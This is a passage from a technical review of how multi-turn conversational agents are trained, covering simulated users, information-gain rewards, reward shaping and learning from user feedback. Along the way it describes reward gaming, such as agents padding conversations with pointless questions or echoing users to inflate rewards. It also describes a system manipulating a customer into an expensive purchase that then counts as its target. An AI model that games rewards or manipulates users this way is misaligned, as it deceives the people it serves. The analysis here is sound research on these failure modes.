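Learning from the replies helped in all three tasks and reduced the number of messages the user had to send by 8% in coding and 17% in writing. This is a sensible use of a simulator, because a predicted reply contains much more information than a score. But the simulated user who judges a discarded draft also sees the earlier drafts and predictions from that round, which a real user would not. Zeng and colleagues used only simulated users and call a study with people the most important next step.

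### How different are simulated users from real ones?

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 language models played the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, with the same service agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers. Most general-purpose models were easier for the agent to serve than people were.

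Simulated customers tend to be too polite and to volunteer too much information. GPT-4o used polite language in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% for people. People also accused and complained more, while simulated customers often just tried another approach. Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of behavior, task results and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

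Simulators also give different final scores than people do. GPT-5.1 gave the agent higher marks than people did for seeming human and for being worth using again, but slightly lower marks for completing the task. People also often disagreed with the benchmark's automatic check of the database. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this disagreement may come from known errors in the benchmark, but a request can also have more than one acceptable solution.

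Overall success rates can hide larger differences. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people in four countries attempted 18 retail tasks, chosen so that the agent's success with simulated users was spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The agent therefore averaged 50% with simulated users, close to its 45.2% average with Americans. But on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of Americans, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Chance explains part of the first gap, since an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Chance is less likely to explain the whole pattern.

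The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. On the full set of retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when one model simulated the customer and 75.9% when another did.

Better instructions don't necessarily help. CollabLLM instructs its simulator to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and avoid effort, which should counteract some of these faults. But when Zhou and colleagues tested instructions based on their findings on 50 tasks, some behaviors became more human while the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

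Describing individual users seems more promising. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* that simulators tend to behave like one generic user. Their method writes a description of a particular user from a recorded conversation, has a simulator play that user, compares the result with the original and revises the description. Ten rounds raised the average similarity, as judged by a language model, from 3.41 to 6.10 out of 10. This is the closest method so far to replaying a conversation with a particular person. One could describe a customer from a finished conversation, go back to the fourth message and try another reply. However, the description would still cover only how that customer reacted to the replies they actually received.

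These differences distort credit only when the error they cause depends on the reply. If a simulator is too easy to satisfy by the same amount after every reply, the error cancels when one reply is compared with another. But suppose the system has made a mistake and can either carry on without comment or admit it first. A simulated customer rarely minds the mistake, but a real one may, so the simulator may give too much credit to carrying on.

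| Reply after a mistake | Success with simulated customers | Success with real customers |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on without comment | 80% | 55% |
| Admit the mistake first | 75% | 65% |
| Credit for carrying on | +5 points | −10 points |

In this invented example, replaying the conversation thousands of times would estimate the +5 precisely, and training would teach the system to ignore its mistakes. Shapley values and longer look-aheads wouldn't help, since they would use the same simulated reactions.

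These studies did not measure errors of this kind, because they compared how often whole conversations succeed, not how much one reply changes the result. Researchers could test this directly by choosing between two replies at random in real conversations and comparing the difference in success rates with the simulator's estimate. By the formula used earlier, detecting the 10-point effect in the table would take about 370 real conversations for each reply. A large company could run that test for a few common decisions, though not for every turn.

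## How can a question that only gathers information earn credit?

A customer writes that they need to change a flight, and the system asks which day they would prefer. The question changes nothing in the booking database and tries the customer's patience a little, but without it the system would have to guess the day. Chess has no moves that only gather information, because both players can see the whole position.

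A system's *belief state* is the set of probabilities it gives to the customer's possible wishes. A question changes the belief state without changing the wish. The *value of information* is the expected result of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of the best action without it. It is zero if no answer could change what the system does, so asking for the customer's favorite color has no value when rebooking a flight.

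Suppose a customer has one of eight equally likely wishes, and three yes-or-no questions each rule out half of those that remain.

| | Wishes left | Chance of guessing right | Rise in the chance | Rise in its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any question | 8 | 0.125 | – | – |
| After question 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.69 |
| After question 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| After question 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

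If a system has to guess right after an answer, the value of that answer is how much it raises the chance of guessing correctly. By this measure the third question is worth four times as much as the first, only because it came last. The questions earn equal credit if we use the logarithm of the probability instead, because each answer doubles the probability of the true wish and so adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). The three add up to ln 8, or about 2.08 nats.

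### Rewarding a change in belief

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, use this logarithm to reward single turns. The basic reward for turn *t* is

log b_t − log b_{t−1}

where b_t is the probability that the system itself gives to the true target after the turn. To measure it, the training program adds the opening of a guess to the conversation and calculates how likely the model is to continue with the right answer. TRACE, the search method described earlier, also tracked the probability of a correct answer, but there the information came from documents rather than from another person.

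The reward for a single turn still depends partly on luck. With eight possible wishes, the system could ask whether the customer wants the first one. A yes would earn 2.08 nats and a no only 0.13, for an average of 0.38. A question that halves the list always earns 0.69, which is less than a lucky yes but adds up to more over many conversations.

Auzina and colleagues trained small models to play Twenty Questions, with another language model answering. They used 1,000 secret words for reinforcement learning and 433 different ones for testing. All the models first learned to imitate good questions. The main comparison was with StarPO, which is GRPO with one score for the whole game.

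| Training | Games won, 1.7 billion parameters | Games won, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| StarPO | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| Belief-change rewards | 24.8% | 33.7% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives the last figure as 35.7%, which doesn't change the ranking. The larger model also did better than StarPO on tasks it hadn't trained on, by 12.6 percentage points at guessing a person's home city, 28.5 at solving a murder mystery and 11.1 at finding the fault behind a customer's complaint. With a limit of 50 questions instead of 20, its lead in Twenty Questions grew to 26 points.

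In one example conversation, a customer's car shakes when it idles because of a worn engine mount. The model trained on belief changes asked about the engine, the oil and the spark plugs, and found the cause with its tenth question. The StarPO model spent much of its conversation guessing the make of the car, and failed. But the simulated customer gave it inconsistent answers, calling the car a Honda, then a Toyota Corolla, then a Honda again. The judge in Twenty Questions could also be lenient, and accepted a winning question that named three kinds of apple at once. These flaws affect every method in the comparison, so the gains are probably real, but the absolute success rates may not mean much.

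### Rewarding replies that change the next action

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, reward a question without knowing the target. Their training program takes the system's next message and calculates its probability twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once with "No information found" in its place. The reward is

average over the next message's tokens of [log π(token | with the reply) − log π(token | without it)]

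If the customer answers "Tuesday" and the system then searches for Tuesday flights, the question earns credit because the answer made that search much more probable. The question earns almost nothing if the system would have run the same search anyway.

Kong and colleagues prove that success requires a minimum amount of information. With M equally likely wishes, a system that is right with probability 1 − δ must have gained at least

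ln M − h(δ) − δ ln(M − 1)

nats, where h(δ) = −δ ln δ − (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ). For eight wishes and certain success, this is ln 8 again. For a 90% success rate it is 1.56, more than the 1.39 that two halving questions provide. The theorem compares the reply with the average over all possible replies, so a reward based on a fixed placeholder only approximates this quantity. And information is necessary but not sufficient, since a system can learn the right day and still book the wrong flight.

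InfoPO should help most when all the attempts in a group fail, because the model then learns nothing from them under GRPO, even if some asked good questions. Early in training, final scores didn't vary within 31% to 38% of a 7-billion-parameter model's groups on two benchmarks, and within 76% on τ²-Bench, a harder successor to τ-bench. InfoPO gives the information reward more weight when the final scores in a group are similar.

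On ColBench, where a model writes programs with a simulated collaborator, InfoPO's programs passed 53.4% of the hidden tests, compared with 45.7% for the best other training method. But on τ²-Bench, which had the most groups without variation, its lead was only about one percentage point. Either the information reward doesn't help much in very long tasks, or the 178 available tasks were too few to learn from.

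The information reward can't replace the final score. Without the final score, the share of ColBench tests passed fell to 28.5%, close to the untrained model's 24.2%. The reward measures whether a reply changed the system's behavior, not whether the change was an improvement. A system could also raise it by repeating the user's words, because they are far easier to predict once the system has read them. Kong and colleagues checked for a related problem, vague questions that draw long, irrelevant answers. Of the 10% of turns with the highest information rewards, 58.8% were specific questions about something the task required and 12.4% were vague. When the weight on the information reward no longer depended on the final scores, vague questions became much more common and conversations got longer.

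### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

An extra reward for gathering information can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this can't happen. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives every situation *s* a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following bonus whenever the system moves from *s* to *s′*:

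F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. The proof uses the same cancellation as temporal-difference credit. With no discounting (γ = 1), the bonuses over an episode of T steps add up to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If every ending has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so the bonuses can't change which policy is best. With discounting, the bonus at step *t* is multiplied by γᵗ, and the intermediate terms still cancel. Ng and colleagues also prove that no other form of bonus is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

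Klassen (2016), in a lecture on the paper, cites an experiment that shows the danger. Two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles near the starting point, collecting the reward each time it rode toward the goal.

The basic belief reward has the right form, with log b as the potential. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that a potential may depend on the whole history of an interaction, so it can be based on a conversation. But the version Auzina and colleagues used for training doesn't meet the other conditions.

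The potential at the end of the conversation isn't zero. In the example with eight wishes, a system that asks all three questions earns 2.08 nats, while one that guesses at once earns nothing. Proper shaping would add a final reward of −log b, which is 0 for the system that knows the wish and 2.08 for the one that guessed. Both would then have the same total, so only the actual result would distinguish them. Without this final reward, a system earns credit for gaining knowledge whether or not it improves the result.

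The training program also replaces negative belief rewards with zero. Suppose a confusing reply lowers the probability of the true wish from 1/4 to 1/8, and the next reply restores it to 1/4. The drop earns zero and the recovery earns 0.69 nats, so the system gains reward even though the probability is back where it started.

Another difficulty is that the beliefs belong to the model being trained, so the potential changes as the model learns. A changing potential can be safe if each bonus uses the potentials in force at the start and end of its step. However, Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that the guarantee for the original task doesn't follow when the potential depends on the learner's own policy. *CIGPO* (2026), which trains models to read evidence over several turns, avoids this by measuring the probability of the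 correct answer with a frozen copy of the model. The guarantee also requires adding the belief rewards of later turns, but Auzina and colleagues judge each turn only by its own belief reward and the final result.

So the belief reward comes with no guarantee, although it worked well in practice. The version without the cut-off at zero, which is closer to the theory, trained worse. Raw belief changes ranged from about −22 to 24, and large negative ones could outweigh the reward for winning. Even with the cut-off, training collapsed when the belief reward had a weight of 0.5 or above, and a weight of 0.1 worked best.

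### How a system learns to ask too much

A fixed bonus for every question is riskier than a reward for what the question achieves. If each question earns 0.1 and success earns 1, fifteen pointless questions earn more than solving the problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the general point that repeated bonuses can favor longer episodes or delayed endings.

The remedy is to subtract a penalty for each question. If success is worth 1, asking all three questions in the example raises the expected result from 0.125 to 1, so asking them is worthwhile as long as the penalty for each is less than about 0.29. Above that, the system should guess. The belief reward alone doesn't reflect this tradeoff, because it is 0.69 for the first question whether the customer is patient or about to leave. Auzina and colleagues therefore subtracted 0.05 per turn, with a win worth 2, and penalized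 repeated questions. Their model learned to ask fewer questions and repeat itself less, and it learned this faster than the StarPO model, which also had a penalty for each turn.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, separate the decision to ask from the quality of the question. In their method, CIGAsk, a question earns credit based on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, as calculated by a frozen model. A second reward depends on whether the request was ambiguous.

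| | Asked at least one question | Asked nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

This second reward doesn't grow with the number of questions, so a model gains nothing by asking more. On questions about financial tables, the trained 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification in 87% of ambiguous cases and 26% of clear ones. Before reinforcement learning, it never asked. When the researchers instructed an untrained model to choose between asking and answering, it asked more often about clear requests (41%) than about ambiguous ones (33%).

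That is a large improvement, but users might still find the trained model tiresome. Only 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so about three in five of the conversations in which the model asked a question would have begun with an already clear request.

Training can also lead a model to ask too few questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained one model with patient simulated users and another with impatient ones. It then tested both with patient users, once with the number of questions fixed to match the number of missing details and once with the model free to stop. When free to stop, the model trained with patient users got answers to 1.9 fewer questions on average than when the number was fixed, and the other model got answers to 4.8 fewer. Both left useful information undiscovered. Training with impatient users had apparently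 taught the other model to stop early even when users were patient.

### Critics that know more than the system

An ordinary critic can also credit a question. If the customer's answer makes success more likely, a good critic's value estimate rises after the answer, and the question gets credit for the increase. It is hard to train a critic that detects this over a long conversation.

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) makes credit assignment easier by having the critic judge whole turns. In a conversation of 20 turns with 64 tokens each, a critic that works token by token has to pass information about the result back through 1,280 steps, while ArCHer's critic has to pass it back through only 20. The critic learns the values of turns by temporal-difference learning, then calculates each turn's advantage. A policy gradient method uses that advantage as the reward at the end of the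 turn to adjust the probabilities of the turn's tokens.

The ArCHer paper tested its method on a version of Twenty Questions with 157 possible words, where the player lost one point for each turn without a correct guess. ArCHer reached an average score of −17 with fewer than 1,000 samples, while PPO needed more than 100,000. Some of this hundredfold gain comes from reusing old games, which PPO discards, rather than from judging whole turns. The policy was GPT-2, which is very small by current standards, but a 7-billion-parameter model learned even faster on an easier version of the game.

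ArCHer's critic receives only the conversation. In *SWEET-RL*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave the critic information that the system never gets. They introduced ColBench for this work. In its programming task, the system receives a rough description of a function and has up to ten rounds to get the details from a simulated collaborator that has the finished code. The system succeeds if its code passes ten hidden tests. The critic also receives the finished code, so it can rate a question about empty inputs as useful if the correct function treats them specially.

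To train the critic, the researchers took pairs of conversations about the same task, one with a better result than the other. The critic gives every turn an advantage, and training raises the probability

σ(β · [sum of advantages in the better conversation − sum in the worse one])

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. As in the methods that divide a final score, the sums alone don't determine how much each turn deserves. The finished code gives the critic a reason to prefer one division over another.

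The trained critic then ranks 16 possible replies at each turn. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the system on pairs of replies, one from the top half and one from the bottom half, making the higher-ranked reply more probable relative to the other. This stage needs no further conversations with the collaborator. The table shows success rates for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Success rate |
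|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Imitating its successful conversations | 28.2% |
| DPO on whole conversations | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL without the finished code | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |

The finished code accounts for 9 percentage points. Without it, turn-level credit did worse than comparing whole conversations, which fits the earlier evidence that finer credit helps only if it is accurate. The critic also needed plenty of data. With 3,000 training conversations, SWEET-RL trailed DPO on whole conversations, and it overtook DPO only with more.

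A critic with extra information must still see the conversation. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) shows that a critic that sees only the hidden state is unsound, and that letting it see the history as well fixes the problem. If a critic sees only that the customer wants to fly on Tuesday, its estimate is the same before and after the system asks about the day, so the question earns no credit. SWEET-RL's critic sees both the conversation and the code, so its estimate can reflect what the system has already found out.

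A critic with access to what the customer wants will also give lucky guesses high scores. If the customer wants Tuesday, booking Tuesday without asking scores well. The same guess scores poorly with customers who want other days, so the credit averages out if training covers enough customers with different wishes. If nearly all the training customers want Tuesday, the system will learn to assume it.

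### When nobody knows the target

Most of these methods require someone to know during training what the system is trying to find out. Auzina and colleagues choose the secret word, Li and colleagues have the correct answer and a label for ambiguity, SWEET-RL has the finished code, and CollabLLM measures task success against a reference answer. InfoPO's information reward needs no target, but it works well only alongside a final score, which in the experiments came from tasks with goals set in advance. ArCHer's critic doesn't need the target either, but it needs reliable rewards from many conversations. Sotopia-RL's judge needs only the finished conversation.

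Real customers rarely have a recorded target. They may not know what they want until they see the options, or they may change their minds partway through. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a real collaborator might have only a general idea of the finished product. Auzina and colleagues note that when a task has several good solutions, training toward a single reference answer may make the system's output less varied.

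The customer's final choice is usually on record, so a company could use it as the target, but the system can influence that choice. If the system talks an undecided customer into buying the most expensive phone, that phone becomes the target. The sales pitch raised the probability of the target, so it can earn as much credit as a question that revealed which phone the customer needed.

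## What does a person's next reply reveal about the turn before it?

Customers often judge the previous turn in their next message, long before the conversation has a result. "No, I meant the return flight" points to a misunderstanding, while "Yes, book that one" suggests that the offer was right. A customer who repeats a question probably didn't get an answer. Using this evidence doesn't require recording a target in advance, replaying the conversation or surveying the customer.

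A person's next reply is easy to misread. A customer may object to a correct refusal, or write "Thanks anyway" after getting no help. A reply also reflects the earlier turns, so a customer who sounds irritated after turn 5 may still be annoyed about turn 2.

### Coding replies as progress or trouble

In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) use replies to assign credit with a method called FACA (Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment). They train customer service agents with a user simulator that writes each message and labels what the customer is doing. The agent sees the message but not the label. FACA converts the label into a score for the agent's whole preceding turn, including any database searches and changes it made before replying to the customer.

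| What the simulated customer does | Score |
|---|---|
| Confirms a proposal, gives a requested piece of information, or ends the conversation satisfied | +1 |
| Replies vaguely, or has an invalid label | 0 |
| Asks for clarification, challenges a proposal, or changes their mind | −1 |

The training program makes eight attempts at each task and compares the scores at the same turn number, normalizing them as GRPO does. The credit for a turn is then

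outcome advantage + 0.5 × reaction advantage

In the earlier GRPO example, three of eight attempts succeeded, giving outcome advantages of +1.29 for the successes and −0.77 for the failures. Suppose that after the third turn, five customers confirm, one is vague and two object. Their reaction advantages are +0.73, −0.44 and −1.60 respectively, so the third turn gets the following credit.

| Reply to the third turn | If the attempt succeeds | If the attempt fails |
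|---|---|---|
| Confirms | +1.66 | −0.41 |
| Vague | +1.07 | −0.99 |
| Objects | +0.49 | −1.58 |

Here the outcome still decides whether the credit is positive or negative, and the reply changes its size. When all eight attempts in a group succeed or all fail, the replies provide the only credit. This happened in 39% of groups for an 8-billion-parameter model and 31% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

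Comparing turns by number is crude because the third turn may be a request for an order number in one attempt and a final offer in another, and customers object to offers more often than to routine questions. FACA also gives a reply's credit only to the turn immediately before it, so an early question that prevents trouble later gets no reaction credit for doing so. Because the bonus isn't potential-based shaping, it could change which policy is best. Zhao and colleagues limit its weight to 0.5 to keep the outcome dominant.

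### What reaction credit added

Zhao and colleagues compared FACA with a version of GRPO that used only the final outcome. Both started from the same model and used the same simulator, tasks and training settings. The test covered nine domains from τ-bench and its two successors, and the table shows the average share of tasks completed over three training runs.

| | 8 billion, outcome only | 8 billion, FACA | 14 billion, outcome only | 14 billion, FACA |
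|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine domains | 34.7% | 40.6% | 42.5% | 52.7% |
| The two telecom domains | 30.3% | 47.4% | 38.5% | 83.2% |
| The other seven domains | 35.9% | 38.6% | 43.7% | 44.0% |

FACA scored higher in every pair of runs, so the overall gain is unlikely to be luck. But nearly all of the larger model's gain came from telecom. In the other seven domains it gained less than half a point on average, and it did worse in two retail domains.

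They also tested whether the content and timing of the replies mattered, using one training run of the smaller model for each version.

| Reaction credit | All nine domains | Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the preceding turn | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| Aligned, with a weight of 0.1 | 36.8% | 45.6% |
| None (outcome only) | 34.7% | 30.3% |
| Shifted by one turn | 33.9% | 29.4% |
| Random sign | 32.7% | 26.3% |
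| Reversed sign | 15.1% | 17.1% |

The benefit disappeared when the credit went to the wrong turn or had a random sign, so it didn't come just from treating turns differently. Reversing the sign rewarded the agent for causing trouble, and it then completed fewer tasks than the 22.7% it had completed before reinforcement learning. The aligned version beat the outcome-only one by much more than the half-point spread among the three outcome-only runs.

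Zhao and colleagues introduce *reaction observability* to explain the telecom result. The term means how much a customer's next reply reveals about a change the previous turn caused. In telecom tasks, the agent tells customers to change a setting on their phone, and they report whether it worked. In airline tasks, the agent changes a booking database that the customer can't see, so the reply reveals less about whether the change was correct.

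This explanation is incomplete. The reinforcement learning used only airline and retail tasks, so informative replies from telecom customers can't have improved the training. The agent must have learned something from airline and retail customers that was especially useful in telecom.

One pair of the 14-billion-parameter runs suggests where FACA's gain came from. Both the FACA agent and the outcome-only agent sometimes tried to operate the customer's phone themselves. The benchmark counts this as an error and ends the conversation after too many errors. In one of the telecom domains, FACA solved 73 tasks that the outcome-only agent failed, and in 68 of those the outcome-only agent had used up its permitted errors. In one example, the FACA agent made two such errors, then asked the customer to change the settings and run a speed test. The other agent made five and failed the task at the final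 test. Returning control to the customer is a useful skill, but the size of the gain depends partly on how many errors the benchmark allows.

FACA also helped on a set of 143 tasks that neither version had trained on, in which a phone assistant offers help without being asked. The smaller model completed 15 instead of 9, and the larger one 19 instead of 15. These are single runs with few successes, so they are only weak evidence that the benefit carries over to new tasks.

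FACA's main limitation is that its labels come from the simulator, which has the customer's whole goal and instructions to confirm the right action and challenge a wrong proposal. Real customers don't label their messages, so a company would have to infer the labels from the text. Zhao and colleagues haven't tested how well FACA works with inferred labels.

Even a correctly labeled reply can give the wrong credit to the turn before it. In a repeat of the smaller model's training, the most common reaction, at 36% of all replies, was to give information the agent had asked for. This reaction always scores +1, so an unnecessary question can earn as much credit as a necessary one. A challenge always scores −1, even when the agent was right to refuse.

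### Credit from a simulated user's feelings

A reply can also show how the other person's mood has changed. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator to track these changes in scenarios where a model must comfort someone, resist pressure, repair trust after its own mistake or get to know a stranger. After each of the model's messages, the simulator updates two numbers from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship. The final score runs from −100 for a breakdown to +100 for a realistic good ending, with 0 meaning no change.

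The reward for a turn is

r = ½ · (fall in negative emotion + rise in relationship) / 100

For each turn, the method subtracts the conversation's average r from that turn's r, multiplies the difference by 15, and adds the result to GRPO's outcome advantage.

| Turn | Change in negative emotion | Change in relationship | r | Adjustment | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | +6 | 0.08 | +0.9 | +1.4 |
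| 2 | +6 | −2 | −0.04 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| 3 | −3 | +1 | 0.02 | 0 | +0.5 |

The second turn gets negative credit even though the conversation did better than average. The changes in mood add up to the difference between mood at the start and at the end, which the final score already measures, so the method would partly count the outcome twice if it didn't subtract the average.

This credit raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from −22.4 to +22.4. The model reached −4.9 without turn credit and +10.0 without subtracting the average. The fully trained model scored +16.6 with a simulator from another company's model family, so most of the gain carried over.

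But some of what the models learned was specific to the training simulator. A version with 32 billion parameters scored +28.7 with that simulator, higher than all 15 existing models. With the other simulator it scored +18.9, behind seven of them. When people compared the existing models, the resulting ranking was similar to the simulators', but it didn't include the newly trained models.

Resisting pressure was the hardest task. All 15 existing models left the simulated user worse off than at the start, while the trained 8-billion-parameter model averaged +0.2. Rewarding immediate relief may be a poor way to teach this skill, because a necessary refusal often upsets people before it helps. In those cases, only the outcome reward can credit the refusal for a better ending.

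Like FACA's labels, these numbers exist only inside the simulator. GELI used the facial expressions of real listeners, but most chatbots have only the text.

### Rereading a reply with hindsight

The text may be enough if a language model can interpret it. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the model being trained to work out what a user's follow-up implies about its previous reply. The credit for each token *i* of the reply is

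log π(token i | conversation, follow-up, reply so far) − log π(token i | conversation, reply so far)

The same model computes both probabilities, but for the first, its prompt also includes the user's next message. This method makes the comparison for the message before the user's reply, whereas InfoPO, described in the previous section, made a similar comparison for the message after it.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers with a full sentence, and the user complains. Suppose adding the complaint to the prompt raises the probability of "YES" from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowers the probability of continuing after it from 0.6 to 0.06. "YES" then gets a credit of +0.12 and the continuation gets −2.3. Training makes the model more likely to stop after "YES", without anyone writing a better answer or giving a score. The method is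 a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns to behave as it would with extra information.

An unrelated follow-up should produce little credit. When a user received a draft email and then asked what 27 times 4 is, the credits were close to zero throughout the draft. When the user instead asked for a more formal version, words such as "Hey" received strongly negative credit.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. They selected 14,000 conversations rich in feedback, with about 50,000 replies that had follow-ups. They also tried a random sample of the same size. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

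| Test | Before training | Feedback-rich conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult problems) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but they come from ordinary conversations that nobody had rated. Imitating the replies in the data doesn't explain them, since training a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model to do so lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, while self-distillation raised it to 46.1. Self-distillation also made this smaller model slightly worse at difficult problems, perhaps because the model interpreted the follow-ups less reliably.

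These tests mostly measure single answers, so they don't show whether whole conversations improved. The method also doesn't pass credit back to earlier turns. It depends on the model understanding the complaint, and it can't distinguish a mistake from missing information. If a user asks for a recipe and mentions a nut allergy only after getting it, hindsight makes the nuts less probable, although the model had no reason to leave them out when it answered.

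Kleine Buening and colleagues used simulated users to test whether a model could adapt to individual preferences. After 50 interactions with a user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time. When the user's preference reversed, the model soon adapted. The researchers warn that users could exploit this to steer a model toward unsafe behavior, because the method doesn't distinguish harmless feedback from malicious feedback.

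### How useful is feedback from real users?

Earlier work found real feedback much harder to use. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, which was collected on a website where people compare chatbots. Feedback made up more than half of users' messages in the later turns of long conversations. Most of it was negative, such as corrections, rephrased requests and requests for missing details.

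Feedback was difficult to detect automatically. In fully annotated conversations, 61% of the messages that GPT-4o-mini identified as feedback were feedback, and it found only 36% of all the feedback. Positive feedback was rare and could be harmful to learn from, because some users praised a model for answering requests that it should have refused.

Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests whose first answers had drawn complaints. They gave it the complaint in one version and only the original request in the other. They trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate these answers. The table shows the trained models' scores on MT-Bench, a test of short questions, and WildBench, a test of longer, more detailed requests.

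| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, complaint hidden | MT-Bench, complaint shown | WildBench, complaint hidden | WildBench, complaint shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Showing the complaint helped in three of four cases on the short questions and hurt in all four on the detailed requests. It may have hurt because a model trained this way learns to guess at unspoken wishes, which is a mistake when the request is already clear. The result doesn't directly contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, who used newer models, different tests and credit for individual words instead of rewritten answers.

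The judges may also have been at fault. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise flawed answers with and without feedback, then checked whether each revision fixed the problem.

| Problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
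| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

They then had a language model compare the two revisions in cases where only the one written with feedback had fixed the problem. For real complaints, the judge picked the fixed revision only 34% of the time when the larger model wrote the revisions, and 54% when the smaller one did. Otherwise it picked the unfixed revision or called a tie. Judges tended to miss the errors that the larger model couldn't fix by itself, and style improvements may have influenced them more than corrections did.

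This weakens the case against user feedback, since Liu and colleagues also relied on automatic judges. But the check on real complaints is uncertain. The model that judged whether a problem was fixed agreed closely with people on planted errors (0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but only weakly on real complaints (0.24). The feedback helped to revise an answer within the same conversation, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't test whether training on it would improve answers to other people.

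That difference matters because much feedback is personal. They estimated that only 47.9% of the real complaints should affect answers to everyone who asks the same question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then wants a vegan one, the new recipe should be vegan, but the next person who asks for pasta shouldn't get a vegan recipe by default.

### Separating corrections from preferences

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents SLIFT, a method meant to learn only what each part of a user's reply supports. SLIFT divides the reply into points and compares each with the original request. A "Fix" is something every good answer to that request would need, such as a correct fact. A "Spec" is a preference compatible with the request, such as an analogy from cooking. A "Null" gives no reliable guidance about the request, as when the user asks for an unrelated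 poem. In one set of real feedback, Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the points as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null.

SLIFT trains two small add-ons to the same model. The first learns from Fix points by self-distillation, so these corrections become part of its normal behavior. The second reads the request and the first add-on's answer, then either leaves the answer unchanged or suggests a refinement. It learns from Spec points when to suggest one. Null points have no effect.

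The table shows average scores on MemoryBench, a test of learning from simulated feedback.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Ministral 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| Self-distillation from the whole reply | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| Fix points only | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| Fix and Spec points, learned separately | 55.9 | 53.2 |

With real feedback, Ministral also scored 3.8 higher on IFEval and 2.5 higher on AlpacaEval. Its IFEval score was about two lower when Spec points went through the same add-on as Fix points. It was about twelve lower when the second add-on never learned to leave an answer unchanged, since unnecessary refinements could make an answer violate instructions it had already followed.

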